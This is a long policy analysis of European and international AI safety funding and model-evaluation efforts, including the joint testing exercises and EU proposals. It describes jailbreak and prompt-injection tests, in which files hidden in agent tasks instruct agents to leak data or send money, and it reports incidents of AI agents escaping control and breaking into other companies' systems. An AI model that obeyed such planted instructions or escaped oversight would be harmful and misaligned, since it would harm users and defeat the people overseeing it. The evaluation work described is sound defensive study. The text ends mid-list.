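The largest of these funds aimed specifically at AI safety is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13 applications.

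Public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia pay into the project alongside foundations and technology companies. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists no government or research council from an EU member state among the partners. The project has so far not linked Britain's safety research to that of France or Germany, though a European scheme could copy it.

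The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set out a two-stage process. Applicants first submitted a short proposal, which the institute judged on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to develop a full proposal with a research sponsor, and a panel independent of those sponsors assessed it. Each partner could also score proposals by its own criteria.

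The partners share an application process without fully merging their money. Researchers in any country could apply, subject to background checks, and the grant agreement is between the host organisation and whichever funder or funders support the project (UK AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). This resembles a real common pot because British money can go abroad. Canada's contribution works more like a virtual one, as it was up to $1 million specifically for Canadian research (Davidson, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, 2025). It went to four Canadian projects, each with $165,000 for one year and a possible second (Brooks, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, 2026).

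Some of the partners also have a stake in the results, because they develop or sell the kind of models that the researchers study. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft also contributed. Their money pays for work that public budgets might not cover, and an independent panel gives some protection against undue influence. But a government that joined would need to know how much the companies' own scores count.

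In February 2026 the British government promised a second round of grants for the summer. Later that year the UK AI Security Institute announced on its website *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. The partners had committed to one round and had no duty to hold another. Alignment research often takes longer than the six to 24 months that the project recommended for most grants, so a researcher who starts a long study cannot count on the same coalition to fund it to the end.

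### RAISE and the AI project of common European interest

The EU has recently put much larger sums into joint AI research, but safety is a minor part of it. RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, has €107 million from Horizon Europe, more than 14 times the EU's grant to ELSA. This distributed network connects existing research teams, data and computing facilities. According to *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*, an article by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, RAISE is meant to help scientists use AI for problems such as cancer, climate modelling and disaster forecasting. The budget includes €75 million for networks of excellence that train and recruit researchers. The Commission expects RAISE to develop gradually until 2034.

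Within RAISE, AI safety mainly means responsible use. The Commission has updated its guidelines on generative AI in research, and CADE expects RAISE to support ethical guidelines too. A biologist can follow such guidelines without learning whether a model can deceive its developers or help design a pathogen. Still, the scheme could be useful to safety researchers. The Brussels Times reported that companies including Mistral and Google DeepMind had pledged support, and that such pledges can include computing capacity and access to advanced models. The Commission could open a network of excellence to research on testing models without building a new organisation, but it has set aside no share of the budget for this.

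The planned important project of common European interest on AI involves far more coordination between governments. EU rules generally restrict subsidies to companies, but governments can use this type of project to get approval for aid to ambitious cross-border work. Income Magazine reported that 19 member states designed the AI project together, with Germany as coordinator, and that it covers the full range of AI technology from development to use. Eleven of the 19 intend to give aid, and they planned to start submitting their projects to the Commission in September 2026 for an early check.

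These governments have agreed on a common industrial aim, but each will pay its own companies. No international panel ranks all the proposals, and no reserve exists to support a strong company in a country that cannot afford the aid. Eight governments helped design the project but have not said they will pay anything. A supporter of joint calls can fairly say that this coordination stops just before the difficult decisions. However, the project has brought together more EU governments than CHIST-ERA's 2025 call did, perhaps because ministers find it easier to join when their money is spent in their own country.

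### Small budgets and heavy administration

Critics object that joint calls are too small to align national programmes and too laborious to expand. According to ERA-LEARN's *Annual report 2024*, national funders committed just over €205 million in 2024 to calls by the networks that began under Horizon 2020, the EU's previous research programme. EU governments budgeted about €127.1 billion for research and development that year, according to Eurostat's *EU R&D government allocations up by 61% in 10 years*, so the joint funding equalled 0.16 per cent of that amount.

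This comparison understates the share because it leaves out calls under Horizon Europe. ERA-LEARN's longer record gives a fairer picture, with national commitments of more than €10.2 billion since 2004, excluding the EU's own contributions. That averages about €500 million a year, or 0.4 per cent of the 2024 budgets, and some of it came from countries outside the EU. Official figures for coordinated research can look higher because they also count payments to shared laboratories such as CERN, as Eurostat's *National public funding to transnationally coordinated research* (2021) explains. A country can pay its CERN subscription every year without changing anything else in its research policy.

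The complaints about administration come from the people who run the partnerships. In ERA-LEARN's *EC Survey on the Administrative Burden of European Partnerships under Horizon Europe* (2024), 70 of 79 respondents reported that the burden had grown since Horizon 2020. Some described consortia with more than 60 partner organisations and funders without enough staff for anything beyond the calls. One respondent wrote that a call now took at least a year because the organisers had to add ethics checks and appeals to a two-stage scientific review. Others reported that small countries often lacked the capacity to take a substantial part, and that the few organisations able to coordinate a partnership came from only four or five EU countries.

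People with a grievance are more likely to answer a survey about burdens, and some of these comments came from only a few respondents. The respondents were also comparing two sets of EU rules, so their answers are better evidence about the design of co-funded partnerships than about joint calls in general. A bilateral call between two research councils would avoid much of the work. But a year's delay matters more in AI safety than in most fields, because the models a project set out to study may be obsolete before it starts.

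The consortia and the European Commission reply that funders keep choosing to take part. Since 2004 funders have launched more than 900 joint calls and paid for over 11,000 projects. The Commission called partnerships "the major success story" of the European Research Area, though it helps pay for them. ERA-LEARN's figures for 2024 are stronger evidence, because 68 per cent of the €205 million went to additional calls without EU co-funding. Those funders presumably thought the work worthwhile even without a subsidy, at least once they had built a network and learned its procedures. To reduce the burden, ERA-LEARN has proposed mapping the differences between national rules and developing standard procedures.

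Joint funding's small share of total research spending is also a weaker objection to using it for AI safety than it looks, because the field is so small that a few million euros can affect its direction. Funders could support it without aligning their budgets for chemistry or history. Ten European funders that each contributed €3 million could run a call about as large as the Alignment Project's first round, if enough qualified researchers applied.

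Ten funders running a joint call might struggle to match the speed of the British institute, which opened applications at the end of July 2025 and announced 60 projects less than seven months later. The institute could move quickly partly because it led the project and had already published the programme's priorities when other funders joined. Ten funders would need longer because they would have to negotiate those priorities, but supporters of joint calls expect that negotiation to bring national programmes together.

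## The view that institutes should align methods and keep budgets national

When AI safety institutes work together, they try to agree on how to measure models: which tasks to set, how to run them and how to score the answers. They mostly leave each country to decide which research to fund and what to do about a worrying result. The institutes have rarely argued for this arrangement at length, but it is how their international network operates.

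This approach is attractive mainly because governments have to commit very little. Institutes can adopt a common test without sending money abroad or committing finance ministries to a spending target, so technical staff can settle much of it without their ministers. A common test can still save work, because an institute that trusts another's method can use its result instead of repeating the test. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared shared definitions to a measuring stick. Countries could read the same scale and choose different policies, depending on how much risk they accept. If the British and French institutes agreed that a model completes three in ten simulated break-ins, one government might bar the model from its ministries, while the other might fund research on network defence.

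But the two countries' research programmes could remain as uncoordinated as before. Every institute might run the same tests well while no government funded interpretability, because a model's test results give little information about gaps in a country's research. Supporters can answer that governments need common measurements before they can coordinate much else. If France and Germany fund rival ways of making a model refuse dangerous requests, they need the same test to compare the two fairly.

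### From San Francisco to NAAIMES

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the network at the Seoul summit in May 2024. CSIS pointed out that the Seoul Statement set no specific goals or mechanisms for it. The signatories wrote only that cooperation "may include" coordinating research, sharing resources and information, developing best practices, and exchanging or jointly developing tests. CSIS urged members to add priorities, deliverables and timelines, since cooperation would take staff time and possibly money.

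The first meeting, in San Francisco on 21 and 22 November 2024, was for technical experts from the EU and nine countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul Statement and were potential members, but in September the US government announced that Kenya would take the last place. The list had not changed when the UK AI Security Institute published *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Germany was therefore represented only through the EU shortly before it opened its own institute.

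Members confirmed the present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, at a meeting alongside the NeurIPS AI research conference in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name omits the word "safety" and fits the members' measurement work more closely than the old one did. The UK also became the network's coordinator, a role in which it helps to shape common approaches to measurement. The announcement mentioned no power to assign tests or money to other members.

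Members agree to exchange knowledge, look for common methods and meet from time to time. Neither the Seoul Statement nor the 2025 announcement sets a minimum budget, requires an institute to test a particular model or obliges a government to act on a result. Joining a test is also voluntary. The United States, which launched the network, did not take part in the third joint exercise, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of each member's role in the tests.

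### The three joint testing exercises

The network has published three exercises in which several institutes ran or scored agreed tests on the same models.

| Exercise | Institutes | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (pilot) | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented facts, multilingual ability |
| February 2025 (multilingual part) | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, United Kingdom | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Response to harmful requests in ten languages |
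| July 2025 | The same nine | In the part on leakage and fraud, two unnamed models acting as agents | Leakage of sensitive information and fraud in nine languages; cybersecurity |

For their small pilot, the three institutes chose a model that Meta had released with open weights, so they did not need Meta's permission to run it. They found that minor differences in method, or in how the model was optimised to run efficiently, could change the scores, which made a larger exercise on method worthwhile.

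#### Harmful requests in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual exercise. The institutes wanted to know whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages, and whether a second AI model can score the answers reliably, since human scoring is slow.

The institutes started with 699 English prompts on five subjects: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Some prompts were harmless, to check that the models did not refuse everything. The institutes then produced more than 6,000 translations, partly by machine, and native speakers checked them. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

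Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages with one open-source toolkit and one AI judge. It gave every institute the same guide for scoring answers by hand, and each institute scored one to three languages. Japan and Australia independently repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings but slightly different computing set-ups.

The models were usually a little safer in English, though by human scoring the other languages stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. Mandarin and Japanese also lagged, although both have plenty of training text. Protection was weakest against jailbreaking and strongest for intellectual property. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, a model sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. The AI judge was useful for a first pass, but subtle cases still needed human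 checking.

Some of the gap between languages may come from the test itself. An acceptable answer had to be relevant as well as safe, and the models produced more gibberish and invented content in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. A low score in those languages could therefore reflect a poor grasp of the language, weak safeguards or both. Literal translation also caused problems, such as English names left in prompts in other languages. For the jailbreaking test, the institutes put the system's instructions and the user's prompt, which real products usually separate, into one message. This made it less clear which instructions the model should follow.

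Vij and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call their findings indicative. Most languages had few people to score the answers, and some scorers changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The main results come from one run per language, though repeated runs in English and Japanese were fairly consistent. Because the report does not show which model got which score, a government could not use it to choose between models. The purpose of the exercise was to produce lessons on method, which a government could use.

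#### Agents that leak data or commit fraud

For the third exercise, the institutes moved from chatbots to agents, which can use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Singapore led the part on leakage of sensitive information and fraud, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on both parts.

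Singapore's part used 79 tasks on each of the two risks. Most came from public collections, and the institutes often had to reword questions as instructions, changing "how can I do this" to "do this for me". Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks. The institutes translated everything into eight languages, this time including Hindi. They tested two models as agents, a small one with open weights and a larger one whose developer had not released the weights.

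In some tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. There were also ordinary requests that an agent could handle carelessly. For example, a user might ask it to publish a set of posts without noticing that one contained a password.

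The institutes had to define safe behaviour separately for each situation. When a user asked for a fake passport, the agent passed only by refusing, but it failed if it refused an innocent request outright. An agent that refused everything would therefore get full marks on the malicious tasks and none on the rest, so an average score would depend heavily on the mix of tasks.

Another choice was how to count tasks that nobody could assess, perhaps because the software had crashed. Seah and colleagues define the pass rate as the number of passes divided by all tasks. If an agent attempts 100 tasks, passes 60, fails 20 and produces nothing assessable in the other 20, its pass rate is 60 per cent. An institute that left out the unassessable tasks would report 75 per cent for the same behaviour. The institutes did leave them out when they calculated how often the human and AI judges disagreed.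 Two countries that publish a "pass rate" without explaining it could easily think they had found different levels of risk.

The tools had to be the same for every language. Some public collections use another AI model to imitate a tool's response, which can vary from one run to the next, so the institutes wrote fixed tools by hand. None of the tools connected to a real bank account or website, which made the test safer and easier to repeat but less realistic. France and South Korea also ran their own variations on the test.

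Drawing on lessons from the previous exercise, the institutes used two AI judges instead of one, asked human annotators to record more about each answer, and translated the instructions to agents and judges into the language of the task. This is good evidence that joint tests change how the institutes work. It does not show any change in what their governments fund, which the exercises did not set out to influence.

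#### The AI Office and the cybersecurity tests

The EU's AI Office took a larger part in the cybersecurity tests than most members. It was one of three that ran the agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The Commission stressed that small changes in a test's design can significantly affect its results. Seah and colleagues accordingly include separate analyses of different prompts and of bugs in the virtual machines, the simulated computers used for the tests. A fault in one of these machines may prevent even a skilled agent from breaking in, and an institute might wrongly conclude that the model is harmless.

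The AI Office's role also brought a regulator into a voluntary exercise. Its staff could use what they learned there about testing agents when they evaluate a model under the AI Act, which gives the Commission legal powers. A method that members adopted voluntarily could therefore support a binding decision. Other members might then negotiate technical details more cautiously, although there is no evidence of this in the published reports.

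#### After July 2025

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found that the network had published no later joint exercise up to November 2026. Smaller groups have continued the work. In the third exercise, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes noticed that agents had trouble with sensitive data even when nobody was trying to trick them. They followed this up in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which tested agents on 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival. They checked, for instance, whether an agent recognised a password as sensitive and considered who would read its message.

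Two institutes can probably agree on a test faster than ten can. But if most of the work shifts to pairs of institutes, it will be harder to keep methods comparable across the whole network. Sixteen months is also a long time in this field, and agents have become much more capable since the institutes tested them in 2025.

The joint tests covered subjects that were relatively easy to share. The multilingual and fraud tests used mostly public prompts, and neither covered biological or chemical weapons. To test the most capable unreleased models, an institute also needs the developer's cooperation, which a common method cannot secure.

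### What members agreed in 2026 and what they left open

The network completed its first best-practice guide in 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. Members wrote it for third-party evaluators, the independent organisations that test models for governments and companies. They intended it to complement existing guidance, notably a document from NIST, the US standards institute.

According to the UK AI Security Institute, members agreed on recommendations in four areas:

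- **Purpose:** evaluators should define what they want to find out before they choose a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks.
- **Comparability:** they should pay attention to how a model produces its answers, including its settings, and to how people or machines score them.
- **Elicitation:** they should keep improving their prompts and tools to find out how well the model can perform at the task in question.
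- **Records:** they should keep suitable logs and check for common faults in the test.

Safety evaluations depend heavily on elicitation, the effort made to draw out a model's capabilities. If one institute gives an agent a single attempt to break into a network and another gives it ten attempts and better tools, they may reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Guidance can make evaluators consider the problem, but it cannot establish when they should stop, because a further attempt might always succeed. Institutes with more money can afford more attempts.

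Individual institutes published papers on three questions the network had not settled. Singapore's institute examined how to test a complete AI system, such as a customer-service agent connected to a company's records, when most methods focus on the model inside it. It recommended realistic test environments and a combination of fixed rules, AI judges and human judges.

Canada's institute argued that evaluators should share as much as possible but withhold details that could help an attacker, such as test data on weapons or successful jailbreaks. Keeping test questions secret also prevents developers from training a model on them. But another institute may need the withheld details to reproduce the result.

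INESIA, the French institute, advised evaluators short of time, computing power, access or expertise to settle first which decision a test will inform, for whom, and which result would change the next step. They can then begin with a light test and go further only if they find something. This approach is sensible for a single institute and fits well with national control over budgets. However, it could work against common methods, because governments with different decisions to make will probably choose different tests.

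Members plan to agree on further guidance, especially on agents. So far they have agreed more on how to run a test carefully than on what should be tested and who may see the results. Governments disagree much more about those two questions, so agreement on them will probably take longer.

### The Franco-German declaration

France and Germany have tried a closer, bilateral arrangement. On 17 July 2026, about six weeks before the German institute was formally announced, they declared that it would work more closely with INESIA. According to an EFE report carried by Infobae, the German bodies involved are the digital and interior ministries and the new institute. The French bodies are the secretariat for defence and national security and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, working through INESIA.

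The two governments said they wanted to deepen cooperation between their institutions and support each other's development in AI safety and security. They said that controlling the consequences of the most advanced AI was fundamental to national and international security. The responsible ministers, Karsten Wildberger and Anne Le Hénanff, also discussed the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Concern about that model may have given the declaration some urgency.

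Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) reported that the declaration set out neither operational projects nor funding. This makes it hard to say what would count as failing to carry it out. The governments did say they want to strengthen the AI Office's expertise and promote their cooperation in the EU, NATO and the United Nations. Alliancy also linked the declaration to a wider Franco-German policy of technological sovereignty, under which Europe would be able to evaluate models without relying on private laboratories or foreign authorities. That ambition goes beyond common methods, towards a shared European capacity.

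Cooperation between two countries has some practical advantages. Both institutes draw on existing public bodies, so their staff face similar coordination problems at home. Both are also backed by security authorities, which might let them exchange findings that neither would send to all ten members of the network. This is only a possibility for now, because the declaration was so general. There is less public record of Germany's contacts with Britain about the new institute.

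### The Paris Call

The most ambitious voluntary text so far is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). On 9 November 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 participants, in person and by video. Governments and AI companies signed the same commitments. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the French presidency described this as a first.

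The signatories promised to establish a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. It would cover loss of control and dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) recognises that NAAIMES can help make methods and results more comparable between countries, and it does not propose a new testing body.

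They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. This is more than the network's members had promised, and outsiders could check it fairly easily by seeing whether the repository exists. But each signatory apparently decides which of its findings are sensitive, so a government could withhold every important result and still comply.

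The signatories want governments and companies to classify serious incidents in the same way and to warn one another in time. They would only explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. Developers made their own promises, including to disclose known risks and to build in ways of shutting a model down. They committed to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and within existing arrangements, which leaves companies considerable discretion.

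#### Who signed

Accounts of who signed differ. The Government of the Netherlands lists the leaders of nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* list only six, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. The leaders of all three took part in the meeting, so the Dutch list may have treated attendance as a signature. Alternatively, they may have signed after the first list came out, because the text remained open to others.

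The Dutch list has nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and Stanciuc adds a tenth, Sakana AI. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent attended, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. No official EU representative took part, according to *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Germany does not appear among the participating leaders or the signatories. Therefore, of the three European countries with AI safety institutes, only France is on every list.

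Governments can also choose which voluntary texts to sign. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that by 21 September 2026 the leaders of more than 20 countries had called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, but that France had not signed. If a different group of countries signs each text, it becomes harder to tell who has promised what to whom.

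#### CeSIA's objection and the case for a voluntary text

CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, objected that the Paris Call was too weak. As Stanciuc noted, the signatories set no common limits on risk. For example, they agreed to measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but did not agree on what result should stop its release. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) added that the French presidency's statement included no timetable or penalties.

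CeSIA had already made the wider argument in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, a newsletter published before the meeting. It wants an international body modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors. This body could set common red lines for AI and verify that countries and companies respect them. CeSIA believes people will abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles. Common measurements would still be useful under this proposal because inspectors need a reliable test, but governments would have to accept the consequences of the result.

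The Paris signatories argued that advanced models cross borders and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. They wanted immediate progress on transparency and incident reporting, which a treaty would be unlikely to deliver. A voluntary text also let companies from several countries accept the same commitments as governments without waiting for each legislature.

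Macron presented voluntary commitments as a step towards law. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) reports an interview in which he said that France would press for European rules and encourage the Americans, Canadians and others to follow. He said of the most advanced AI, "On est en train de créer le début d'une régulation" ("We are creating the beginning of regulation"). Japanese prime minister Sanae Takaichi was closer to the institutes' usual position. According to Libnanews, she supported more exchange on how to assess risks but stressed that states could supervise models differently.

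Both leaders could support the same work on evaluation, which is a real strength of keeping to methods. For the same reason, their agreement reveals little about what either would do if a test went badly. The absence of the United States supports both sides of the argument. A government that would not sign a voluntary text is unlikely to accept international inspectors soon, so CeSIA's proposal could take many years. But the absence also weakens the Paris Call, because Google and Meta can go on releasing advanced models without having promised its signatories anything under it.

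## The view that Europe needs a common evaluation capacity and binding duties

A good evaluation of a dangerous model helps every country where people use that model, whoever paid for the test. Each government therefore has a reason to leave the expensive work to others, and a voluntary text such as the Paris Call doesn't prevent this. Supporters of a common European capacity want a shared body that can examine the most advanced models, with secure funding and legal duties to give it what it needs. They disagree about how to combine these elements, and most of their proposals would bind companies far more than governments.

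Supporters of this view start from risks that no country can keep out. Shortly before the EU's digital ministers met on 1 December 2026, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had solved some of the mathematics behind two post-quantum encryption standards, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* described the flaws as theoretical, but a practical attack would threaten messages, personal data and software updates wherever organisations had adopted the standards, including in countries that had never tested an AI model.

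Few people can find such problems. The AI Office employed more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Safety teams of 40 in all 27 member states would require 1,080 specialists, and governments would have to compete with AI companies for them. CFG's *AI Preparedness* recommends that governments hire AI experts at close to industry pay, which a small ministry could hardly offer to a whole team.

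Suppose, for illustration, that a thorough evaluation of one model costs €1 million and developers release ten such models a year. Five countries that each test all ten would spend €50 million in total. A shared body could do the work for €10 million, or €20 million if a second team repeated every test. But if one country pays the €10 million and publishes the results, the other four get them free, so each country has an incentive to wait for another to pay. A binding agreement to pay €2 million each would remove that incentive.

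### The Commission's Action Plan of July 2026

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adopted on 7 July as COM(2026) 577, was a step towards a shared EU evaluation capacity. The Commission noted that most of the leading organisations that evaluate models before release operate from outside the EU. It called it urgent to have some of that expertise and infrastructure within the EU, and announced three tools for this purpose.

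| Tool | Purpose | Who sets it up | Due | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation capacity | Assess the risks of advanced models, including cyber risks, and check whether developers' safeguards work | Commission, through a dedicated call | 2027 | Developers can use it as their outside evaluator |
| Blueprint for structured access | Set out how developers can give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber capabilities | Commission, with the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA | Last quarter of 2026 | Guidance, with no new obligations for developers |
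| Secure testing platform | Try out AI for cyber defence in simulated systems | ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre | Last quarter of 2026 | Participants bring their own access to models and pay their own costs |

The evaluation capacity comes closest to what supporters of this view want. Its role depends on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models generally have independent outside experts examine those models. The new capacity would test what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. The developer would send the evaluators' report and its own to the AI Office, which would decide whether to act.

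The capacity would therefore supply evidence without certifying that a model is legal, and a developer could still hire a British or American evaluator instead. However, since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect, the AI Office has been able to demand access to a model in order to evaluate it. The AI Act also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations. If it appointed staff from the new capacity, a developer could not simply refuse them access.

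Under the Commission's plan, the common capacity would build on evaluation skills that already exist in the member states and give early warning of risks in other fields, such as biotechnology. The Commission expects it to be operational in 2027, according to its press release *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That leaves little time to run the call, choose a winner and recruit staff.

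The access blueprint deals with an earlier obstacle, which is that some developers let only selected organisations use models with advanced hacking abilities and rarely explain how they choose. The Commission and ENISA plan to write security conditions and criteria for different kinds of applicant, including public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and researchers. They also want contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. The Commission will also explore buying access jointly with member states. A joint purchase would give Europe some bargaining power that the guidance alone would not, because a developer could ignore the guidance.

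The testing platform has a narrower use, which is to test whether a model is useful to defenders. An electricity company could use it to check whether a model finds and repairs weaknesses in a simulated control system before giving it access to the real one. ENISA would select participants and combine their results, while participants would choose their own tools and methods. The Commission stresses that assessing a model's risks under the AI Act requires different skills.

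The Commission gave no budget for any of these tools. It mentioned about €200 million for research and development on AI and cybersecurity up to the end of the current EU budget in 2027, and €100 million of investment in defence technology companies, part of which will go to cybersecurity and AI firms, but neither sum is a budget for evaluating models. Without a budget, it is impossible to tell whether the evaluation capacity will be a team of ten or a rival to the British institute.

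The Action Plan is also a policy statement, so it obliges no government to lend staff, pay a contribution or share a finding. It adds the prospect of EU money to the voluntary network of institutes. Member states pay into the EU budget whether or not they are interested in AI safety, so a body funded from that budget would not need each of them to volunteer.

### What governments asked for in autumn 2026

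Finland and Estonia asked for stronger EU action on AI in a letter that Politico published on 12 November, the day before EU leaders met to discuss the technology. According to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, the two governments wanted EU-level measures for responding to serious AI incidents and warned that Europe needed an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models and their risks. The Greek outlet Oikonomikos Tachydromos linked the concern to incidents that summer, in which AI agents had escaped control and broken into other companies' systems.

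"EU-level measures" could mean a contact list or a legal duty to report an incident within hours. The difference matters because a company that has lost control of a model may prefer to investigate quietly before it warns anyone. In the same letter, Finland and Estonia called for investment in European frontier models, partly to give Europe influence over how AI develops. They presented evaluation and industrial policy as parts of one effort, although a government could easily support evaluation without the industrial policy.

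Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, argued that AI does not stop at state borders and that countries must therefore write the rules for the most powerful systems together, according to UA.News' *Estonian PM Michal urges Europe to develop its own AI capacity*. His justice and digital minister, Liisa Pakosta, went further and called for a central EU authority to oversee AI, ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reported. A central authority could save small countries from building their own, but as a supervisor it would not necessarily fund research or develop better tests.

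In October, Hungary circulated an informal discussion paper proposing a network of national contact points for cases in which a developer loses control of a model, and a pool of independent evaluators with security clearance. The evaluators would need clearance in advance, because someone who has to wait months for it cannot help in an emergency. But governments would have to trust one another's vetting for the pool to work across borders.

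The Hungarian government's most ambitious idea is a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. Zoltán Tanács, the science and technology minister, said these experts could join a company's work while it was still developing and testing a model, assess the model's risks, and slow or stop development if they judged it dangerous (444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026)). He argued that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough. Newsbomb reported that Hungary also wanted to require independent evaluators in frontier laboratories.

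Such a team would need a new law. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market, but these powers do not extend to stopping a training run in California. An American company could refuse to admit the team and either stay out of Europe or release its model there later. Tanács therefore wanted the EU to push for an international agreement as well.

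None of these requests has legal force, since the Commission normally proposes EU laws. Hungary and Estonia are also among the governments that have been late to set up the national supervision the AI Act already requires, according to ERR News and the Armenian news site Mitk.

### Dublin and the ministers' meeting of 1 December

EU leaders held their first meeting devoted to AI in Dublin on 13 November. They settled very little, and had not intended to. The Irish presidency's *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government* described the format as open discussion and strategic reflection. Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, said afterwards that the aim had been to establish positions of principle, which governments would make concrete later (Calea Europeană's *Nicușor Dan, după primul summit în care liderii UE au discutat*).

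The leaders heard from Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned of severe risks from AI. Mensch asked for speed, money and close coordination between member states, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). Most of the follow-up concerned his subject. António Costa, the president of the European Council, said that Europe needed substantial extra funding to catch up with its competitors, and that the next long-term EU budget would be decisive (InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026)).

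On safety, the leaders discussed international cooperation on advanced systems. Costa suggested that the EU could use its experience with the AI Act to help shape international standards at the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. He announced that leaders would return to AI on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen in Belgium. Finland and Estonia will therefore have to wait at least until then for an answer from the leaders as a group, and another discussion would not create a body or a legal duty.

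When digital ministers met in Brussels on 1 December, several called for an international agreement on AI safety, but their priorities differed. Tanács wanted the EU to speak with one voice. Anne Le Hénanff of France said Europe should play a major part in creating a framework. Dariusz Standerski of Poland asked for more investment and an automated response to cyberattacks, while Karsten Wildberger of Germany wanted Europe to catch up in developing advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called for very strong coordination between governments and industry.

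These aims are compatible, but each costs money and competes for the same specialists. A government that mainly wants to catch up may send its best engineers to Mistral, while one that mainly fears an accident would want some of those engineers to test Mistral's models.

### A single European laboratory

Some supporters of common action want a "CERN for AI", a publicly funded laboratory that would bring Europe's researchers and computing power together. Twelve governments founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, by treaty in the 1950s. Its members must contribute to a common budget, roughly in proportion to national income, and their scientists use the same machines. A similar treaty for AI would bind governments much more tightly than a joint call, because they would owe contributions every year and could not withdraw as soon as their own teams did badly.

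CERN's physicists publish their results openly, but a laboratory that trained frontier models could not safely publish everything it made, because others could use the models for cyberattacks or weapons. Its members would have to agree on who may see a model and who may profit from it. CERN's founders largely avoided such questions by ruling out military work.

A laboratory could concentrate on safety in several ways:

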